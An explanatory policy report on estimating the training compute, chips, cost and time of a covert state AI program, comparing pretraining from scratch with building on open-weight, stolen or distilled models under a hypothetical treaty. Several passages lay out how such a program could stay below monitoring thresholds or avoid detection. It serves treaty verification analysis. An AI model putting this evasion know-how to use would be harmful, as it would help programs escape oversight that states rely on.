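# Pretraining from scratch versus building on open or stolen base model weights

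## Training stages, weights and how compute is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further. An organisation can therefore get a strong model of its own in two ways. On the from-scratch route, it starts with random weights and does all of the training itself. On the built-on route, it starts with weights that another developer has trained, either from an open-weight model, which anyone may download, or from a stolen copy of a model that its developer meant to keep private.

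Whether a developer pretrains from scratch or builds on existing weights matters to outsiders once a treaty limits training. Suppose a group of states agrees to declare large training runs and keep every run below a fixed amount of computation. If one member suspects another of having an undeclared program, an analyst has to estimate how many specialised chips, months and people that program would need, and whether the work would cross the agreed limit. No such treaty is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that argues for a halt to the most advanced AI development. They count secret projects on undeclared chips among the significant challenges for their scheme.

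### What each stage does to a model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model predicts the next token (the forward pass). The backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages because they help it predict text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

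Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing model, usually with text from a chosen field. Compute is calculated the same way, but the program needs compute only for the new tokens.

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a comparatively small set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, often many times, without example answers. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by testing the code it produced, and training makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they advised regulators not to count it. That advice was soon outdated. In a study for the European Commission, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* and co-written by Heim, Erben, Negele and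 colleagues (2025) cite the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose later training took about a fifth of its total compute. They recommend counting all compute used to update the final model's weights unless there is a clear reason not to.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can replace part of pretraining or supply the examples for fine-tuning. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training, cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A full count would also include the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs, but most current rules count only the student's training run.

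"Post-training" has two meanings. In a laboratory, it means all training after pretraining. In the MIRI draft, it also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Long continued pretraining of an old open-weight model therefore counts as post-training under the draft and is subject to a lower compute limit.

A program that trains a model from scratch must pretrain it and, to produce an assistant or an agent, must then add fine-tuning and, in current practice, RL. A program that builds on existing weights skips the initial pretraining, and the training it still needs depends on those weights. Developers often release models after fine-tuning and RL, so if the model already does what the program needs, no further training is required. To add a new specialty, the program can use continued pretraining, fine-tuning, RL or a combination. Distillation can be used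 in both cases.

### Two ways to estimate a run

Compute is commonly counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A run's compute is the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second.

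An analyst who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can count the operations directly:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, a figure that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

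An analyst who knows the hardware instead can use:

FLOP ≈ chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak of 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A thousand H100s running at 35% utilisation for 20 days (1.73 million seconds) perform 1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 1.73 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the model in the previous example.

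The two sums agree here because the numbers were chosen to match. With real programs each can go wrong, and in different places.

Errors with the size-based formula are most common for mixture-of-experts models, which hold many groups of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If the hypothetical model had 100 billion parameters in total but only 10 billion active for each token, using the total would give 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times too many.

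Errors in the hardware formula often come from the number format. Chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and each halving of the length roughly doubles the operations per second. An analyst who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the run used 8-bit will get about half the true count. The size-based formula avoids this problem because it counts operations regardless of length, but the rules differ on whether length should affect the count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that every operation count the same. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the total in the run's own format and the equivalent in 16-bit operations. The two rules give the same answer for an 8-bit run, but for a 32-bit run the MIRI figure would be about twice as high, if one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones.

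RL causes a larger error because the model generates many attempts and the developer may train on only some of them. Generation needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter per token. If the model generates ten attempts at a task and the developer trains on one of the same length, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training, so an analyst who counts only training tokens misses 20 of every 26 operations. The gap can be far wider, as in an example from Erben and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, some 500 times less. They would count the self-play because the games were useful only to the model learning from them.

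The hardware formula counts all of this generation because it runs on the same chips, but the formula needs a different utilisation figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and no more than 20% for RL, which consists largely of generating text. An inspector who applies a pretraining figure to an RL cluster will therefore overstate the FLOP. The inspector also can't tell from chip time alone how much of the work was training and how much was running finished models for users.

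When developers use their own records, the two methods give fairly similar results. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI gives its best estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, and about thirty for those based on guesses about hardware and duration. An estimate of a secret program would usually belong in the second group.

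When a model's size and hardware are both unknown, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. This method can easily mislead when a model is built on existing weights, because a good score reflects the original developer's pretraining as well as whatever the second developer added. In Epoch AI's database, the main compute figure for a model also includes the compute used to train any pretrained base. Fine-tuning compute has its own column, and only that column indicates roughly how much the second developer used.

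### The final run and the whole project

Both formulas cover only a single run within a larger project. Before committing thousands of chips to a final run, a developer collects and filters the data, tests designs at small scale, abandons some runs and repairs others, and may generate artificial training text.

Denain and Wu estimated how much more developers spend on research compute in total than on final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Most of their models were public, so the cost of the final runs could be estimated separately. Final runs took 22.6% of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. Total research compute spending was thus roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs, though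 each figure has a wide margin of error. The ratio in FLOP is probably smaller than the ratio in spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

A secret program would not be at the frontier, and it might hope to skip much of this exploration by copying what already works. There is little evidence for such a saving. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not, although Z.ai is also a follower. Epoch AI also notes in a separate analysis that firms of this kind still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. An analyst who counts only the final run will therefore underestimate the compute a from-scratch program needs, unless the program already has a tested recipe. A program that builds on existing weights benefits from the experiments, failed runs and data preparation behind them. It does not learn how to repeat that work, however,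 and its own additions will need some experiments too.

Rules on compute mostly ignore the wider project. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, and there is no agreed standard. The EU's AI Act also counts activities that enhance a model before its release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but both the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded branches. For any suspected program, an analyst therefore needs to estimate both the compute of the final run, which determines whether a limit applies, and the compute of the whole project, which determines how many chips the program must find and keep running.

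### Why agreements count compute

A treaty against dangerous AI would ideally limit what models can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* chooses FLOP instead because nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model already exists. Compute can be estimated in advance with either formula, since a developer has to settle the model's size and the amount of data, and reserve the chips, before a large run begins. A lawful developer can then tell beforehand whether a planned run needs approval, and an inspector can compare the plan with the chips on site.

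The other reason is that chips are physical objects, which states can trace through sales records, electricity use and inspections. Large training runs need thousands of specialised, expensive processors from a small number of manufacturers. A run's total compute depends on time as well as the number of chips, so a given total takes longer with fewer chips. The example run, which takes 20 days on 1,000 H100s, would take 200 days on 100. For this reason the MIRI draft limits both the FLOP of a run and the size of any cluster outside monitored sites. The draft says intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100). It relies on domestic authorities to help find smaller sites, but other states can hardly count on that help when they suspect the government itself.

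Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. MIRI cites an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year as methods improve, and says the recent trend looks faster. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. When a program builds on an existing base model, an inspector who counts its chips and hours also misses the computation that someone else did earlier, on other chips, which contributes to the model's abilities.

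## Which existing weights a program could start from

How much earlier computation a program can reuse depends on whose weights it can get. Besides using open or stolen weights, it can benefit from this computation by using the answers of a model that a company offers only over the internet.

### The strongest open-weight models

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the model sizes below come from the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

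| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 to 52 billion |
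| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, China | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion to read a token, 16 billion to write one |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | early 2026 | 398 billion | 13 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | August 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion |

*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) lists 49 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4, while Raschka lists 52 billion. This difference changes an estimate of the model's training compute by only 6%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, the size-based formula gives estimates that differ by a factor of two, depending on which active count is used.

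A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its strength. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms the older V4-Pro, which has almost three times as many parameters. The company is phasing V4-Pro out of its own service, but anyone who downloaded the weights still has them.

DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B under Apache 2.0, and Arcee AI chose OpenMDW, all of which allow almost any use. Moonshot and Mistral wrote their own licences. A lawful company has to comply with these terms, but a secret state program can ignore them. So many people download these models for ordinary reasons that an inspector who found the files on a server would learn very little.

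It matters whether the developer published a base model or only the finished product, and most of the strongest releases are finished products. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training Kimi K3, after first cutting hacking material from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and the release of the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon describes Ergo as an agentic reasoning model.

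Trinity Large is the exception in the table. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists two base checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the same run. The company saved one after 10 trillion tokens, before the final phase of smaller weight adjustments, and the other after the full 17 trillion. Other available base models include a 535-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open research project, and a 280-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE family, both listed by Raschka.

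A program that insists on a true base may have to accept a weaker model. Arcee AI compared the preview version of its Trinity model with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta had released a year earlier, in April 2025. The two were roughly level. Trinity did better on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics competition, and worse on two harder tests of knowledge and science. The comparison probably understates the quality of the base, since Arcee AI had adapted the preview on only 20 billion tokens, about a thousandth of its pretraining text.

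Commercial developers routinely build on finished models, including foreign ones. The US companies Nous Research and Fireworks both started from Chinese weights. Nous Research fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B to make its own model, and Fireworks post-trained Kimi K3 to reason more briefly. A program that did the same would have public examples to learn from.

Developers who release open weights rarely publish everything that went into them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) separates open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers, such as Marin and the US institute Ai2, also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable releases it checked included the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. A program could therefore not repeat the pretraining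 of these models from what their developers published.

Developers also hold some models back. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), so a program that wants a Qwen model has to start from an older one. As of September, DeepSeek had not yet launched V4.1-Pro, the larger version of V4.1-Flash.

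### The gap to the closed frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several benchmarks on a scale that stays fixed over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

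Such figures go out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it, and the gap then grew by 29 days as no stronger open model appeared. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

Averages from other groups are close to this. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on its combined index, a difference about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data on task length from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. That lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

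The gap is wider in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open models in cybersecurity, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The gap between open and closed models is wider on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test.

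The scores Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how large the difference can be. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On very long tasks drawn from Amazon's own business, which the company keeps out of its training data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1%, Ergo 20.5% and Fable 5.2 72.6%. Amazon benefits from a test that ranks its model first among open ones, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate the lead of its closed competitors. By Amazon's figures, Mistral Large 4 is about level in coding with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation.

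For a secret program, a gap of three or four months behind closed models is the optimistic estimate. If the program needs its model to do long, unsupervised work, something closer to eight to ten months is a better assumption. All of these figures start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

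A model that trails the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A program seeking to produce such attacks might not need to train the model further.

Starting from an open model a few months behind the best closed ones is a temporary disadvantage today, because a better open model will probably follow. If a treaty stopped large training runs, a program could lawfully download nothing better than what developers had already released. The existing closed models would keep their lead, and a stolen copy of one would be worth more than it is now.

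### Stolen weights

Only a few leaks of weights are publicly known, and the two best-documented ones began with people the developer had given access to. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to be Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and that Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2.

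Neither leak gave anyone a model near the frontier. Meta had already planned to share LLaMA widely, and Mensch called the leaked Mistral model an old one. Both leaks became known only because the people responsible published the files. A government that obtained weights for its own program would have good reason to keep that secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how often this has happened.

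*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, is the standard assessment of the risk that weights will be stolen. It describes 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest would withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues judged that the highest level was out of reach at the time and that some of the measures it needs would take about five years to put in place, so no company would reach it before about 2029.

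Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). In the same month, researchers at the security company Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details, but said that weights, source code and conversations were unaffected and that Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

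The findings on weights come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to play down a loss. Still, the findings are consistent with developers guarding weights more closely than office systems. The cases are better evidence that people are trying to steal weights, or can get part of the way, than that anyone has succeeded.

A stolen model would be better than an open one, but it might be harder to use. Its lead would be the months of lag described above if it was already on sale, and longer if its developer had not yet released it. Developers who publish weights also publish the model's design, the code to run it and often a technical report. Arcee AI, for example, also gives ready-made commands for half a dozen common software tools. A company that never meant to share a model has no such package, and its software may work only on its own systems.

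Even openly released weights can be hard for others to run. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run the model at first. A program using stolen weights could not ask the developer for help. This would probably delay a state with good engineers by weeks or months, since the main designs of large language models are public, but it would take up some of the program's few skilled people.

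Theft also requires an insider or an intrusion, which someone may discover. The victim can search its records, and its government has a strong motive to investigate, whereas nobody investigates a download of open weights. An outside analyst therefore has some chance of learning from the victim that a program started from stolen weights, but almost no chance of learning about an open-weights program this way. The victim's silence is only weak evidence that no theft occurred, because it may not notice a theft and may not tell anyone if it does.

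### Training on the answers of closed models

Distillation gives a program some of a closed model's ability without its weights. The program still needs a student model to train, either one it pretrained itself or an open one.

The US and China disagree about whether Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

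The two sides disagree mainly about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, open Chinese models would fall further behind once American companies closed off access, but if the other two are right, they would fall back only a little.

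To the extent that the US accusation of distillation is true, open models such as Kimi and Qwen already have some of the closed American models' capabilities, and a program can get these by downloading the weights, without querying an American company. A program that did its own distillation would be easier to notice, because the company hosting the teacher model sees every request. The accusation suggests that companies or agencies can detect large-scale distillation, but it does not show that they could detect a smaller, more selective effort.

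### Why nobody can prove that copies are gone

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a treaty ordering states to delete dangerous weights would not work, because a state that had deleted a model could not prove it to the others. Barnett works at MIRI, and the argument supports the institute's case for stopping dangerous training before it happens.

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also run many instances of a model on different chips and save checkpoints throughout training, so by the end of a run there are many copies in many places. An inspector would have to account for all of them, and for any copy made before the inspection began.

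Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of a training run might not show where every copy of the weights went, because someone could extract weights from the hardware without appearing in the records. The developer, who controls the building and the machines, could do this far more easily than an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If only a few people have received a model, he thinks the authorities might stop it from spreading further, but that it would be extremely difficult to confirm that none of them had passed on a copy. There is little prospect of doing either for weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

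If deletion cannot be verified, the remaining option is to control the chips that run the model. Barnett considers this much harder than controlling training, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small to monitor under a treaty.

Barnett's claim already holds for strong mid-sized models but is less certain for the very largest. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold its weights, or about 35 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 552 billion parameters, would fit on about seven. Newer chips have more memory, which lowers both numbers.

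His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify into a dangerous one, so a good starting point for a secret program could count as dangerous even if it does no harm as released. An analyst should therefore assume that a state still has every model it has ever held, whatever it has declared. That covers every open-weight model in the table above and, for a state with its own AI companies, their unreleased models.

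## Compute, money and time to pretrain a base model

A state that holds old weights may still decide to pretrain a model, because the old weights are too weak or because it does not trust weights that a rival produced. Arcee AI, the US company behind Trinity Large, also chose to pretrain, but for commercial reasons. In the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models*, chief executive Mark McQuade says that until 2025 the company further trained other developers' models for its customers. It started mostly from Llama and Mistral models, and 64 H100 chips were enough. Then Chinese companies began to release most of the best open models, and many of Arcee AI's American customers refused to use them. To pretrain its own largest model, the company needed 2,048 chips, each about twice as fast as an H100.

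Arcee AI has disclosed the size, chips and duration of that run and what the money paid for, so an outsider can check most of the estimate.

### The Trinity Large run

For Trinity Large, with its 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion pretraining tokens, the size-based formula gives:

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware formula overestimates this run's compute if it assumes typical chip utilization. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Lucas Atkins, Arcee AI's chief technology officer, said that pretraining took 33 days, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, which puts the B300 at roughly twice the speed of the H100's generation. At that speed, the cluster could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days. The run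 therefore used only about 11% of the chips' peak, far below the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. An analyst who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 30%, would have estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the actual total.

Part of the gap probably comes from the model's design. A model with so few active parameters does little arithmetic for each token, but its chips still have to exchange data. Sirovatka and colleagues made each expert larger and activated fewer of them to speed up the run. They also switched from 8-bit to slower 16-bit arithmetic after their first attempts failed. The chips were brand new and often faulty, and Atkins recalled that the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs.

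Atkins also said that the first ten days went badly. If those days are among the 33, the successful run took about 23 days and used about 16% of peak, which is still low. The smaller Trinity Mini used about 9% by the same calculation, though Arcee AI trained it on fewer chips for part of the time. An inspector who suspects a program of training a very sparse model should therefore allow for utilisation of 10 to 15%.

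Press reports and Arcee AI differ on what $20 million paid for. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital to build an open reasoning model* give it as the price of the 33-day run. Arcee AI's launch post, which Interconnects quotes, describes it as the cost of the "entire effort", which covered four models over six months and included compute, salaries, data, storage and operations.

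The chip-hours support the company's account. The run took 2,048 × 33 × 24 ≈ 1.6 million B300-hours, so if it alone had cost $20 million, Arcee AI would have paid about $12 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, which has the same peak speed as an H100. Doubling that rate for the B300, which is twice as fast, gives $3 to $6 an hour, or about $5 million to $10 million for the final run.

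Even $20 million may be too low for the whole project. McQuade told Interconnects that the company had committed 65 to 70% of its capital to these models, and VentureBeat puts that capital at just under $50 million, which would make the commitment more than $30 million. The company may not have spent all of that, and some of it may have been for later versions. The $20 million is therefore a documented figure for a small company's first large model, but not an upper limit.

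### Trinity Large beside older runs

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the standard example of a strong model trained cheaply. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training total of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for an extension to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million. The company says this excludes its earlier research and its trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data.

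Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training on the model card.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Days | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,384 H100 | about 78 | $46–93 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800 | about 57 | $5.6 million, by DeepSeek's count |
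| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 512 H200 | just over 30 | $0.6–1.1 million |
| Trinity Mini | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | up to 512 H200 | about 45 | $0.8–1.7 million |
| Trinity Large (January 2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 B300 | 33 | $5–10 million |

The training times for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are chip-hours divided by the number of chips. All the costs except DeepSeek's are estimates, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by Denain and Wu's prices, with the price doubled for the B300.

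Meta and DeepSeek trained on almost the same amount of text, but Llama took more than eleven times as much compute. Meta chose a dense design, in which every parameter is active for every token, because it expected training to be more stable. The scale of the run also caused interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected ones in 54 days of pretraining, about one every three hours, most from faulty hardware.

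The hardware formula works well for these two runs, unlike for Trinity Large. Both used about 35% of their chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so its share of the 8-bit peak was lower.

Dollar figures are the least reliable part of the table, because they depend on the price of a chip-hour. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's cloud price of $14.21 an hour for a B200, a chip of the same generation as the B300. At that price, the Trinity Large run alone would have cost about $23 million, more than Arcee AI spent on everything. DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $20 million if an H800 were priced at half the hourly rate of a B200. Amazon's figure is a list price for short bookings, and a developer that commits to thousands of chips for months would expect to pay less. Still, careful analysts who agree on the number of chips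 and days could differ on cost by a factor of three or four.

A secret program can't easily rent thousands of chips from a commercial cloud without the provider noticing. It would more likely use state-owned chips, so its main expense would be buying them before the run. Chip-hours are a more useful measure of such a program than dollars. The Trinity Large cluster is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, less than half of the roughly 10,000 at which, according to the MIRI draft, intelligence services should be able to find a data centre. With a quarter as many chips at the same speed per chip, the run would take about 130 days.

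The estimate is much higher if the program wants to match the best open models of late 2026. Pretraining a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times as much as Trinity Large. On Arcee AI's cluster, this would take almost nine months at Trinity Large's utilisation, or about three months at Llama's. To finish in 33 days at Trinity Large's utilisation, the program would need about 16,400 B300s.

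A university laboratory can now pretrain much smaller base models. *Puro-2B* (August 2026) describes a model pretrained on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards for at most $5,090. The two phases of training took about 22,500 card-hours. The paper compares the model with Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024 that is far below the level a state program would want.

### What the final run leaves out

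Arcee AI decided to build a very large model in July 2025 and released the preview of Trinity Large in January 2026. Pretraining took 33 days of those six months. Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing the model's design and working out how to implement it. Securing the cluster also took quite a while, and the rest of the schedule depended on when the chips would become available. A state that already had the chips would avoid that wait but would still have to do the design work.

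Arcee AI trained smaller models first to find problems cheaply. *The Trinity Manifesto* describes the earliest, a 4.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 8 trillion tokens, as a test of whether the company could pretrain at all. Arcee then trained Trinity Mini to rehearse the mixture-of-experts design, and used spare chip time to train Trinity Nano. By the size-based formula, the three together took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much as Trinity Large.

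Despite rehearsal, the first attempts on the large cluster failed. After about a trillion tokens, some experts stopped contributing and the model stopped improving. A trillion tokens is 6% of the run, so each failure wasted about two days. The ten bad days that Atkins described add up to about 490,000 chip-hours, worth $1.5 million to $3 million at the prices above. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several single fixes, but each only delayed the collapse. Short of time, they made six changes at once, and the run became stable. They never found out which of the six mattered, so anyone trying to repeat their success would have to copy them all.

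Preparing the data also took compute. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training text, assembled a mix of 20 trillion tokens, from which Arcee AI drew its 17 trillion. Language models generated more than 8 trillion of the tokens for DatologyAI, mostly by rephrasing web pages. If those models were as large as Trinity Large, generating the text took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in forward passes, a sixth of the compute used in the final run. Processing the source documents perhaps doubled that. DatologyAI's models may have been smaller or larger than Trinity Large.

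Arcee AI's $20 million includes data, but the price it paid DatologyAI may not reflect DatologyAI's full costs, since Atkins noted that a strong Trinity model is good for DatologyAI too. A secret program would need a data partner it could trust, or would have to do the data work itself. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, pointed out that a team could also download the best fully open dataset, though he expected the resulting model to be somewhat worse.

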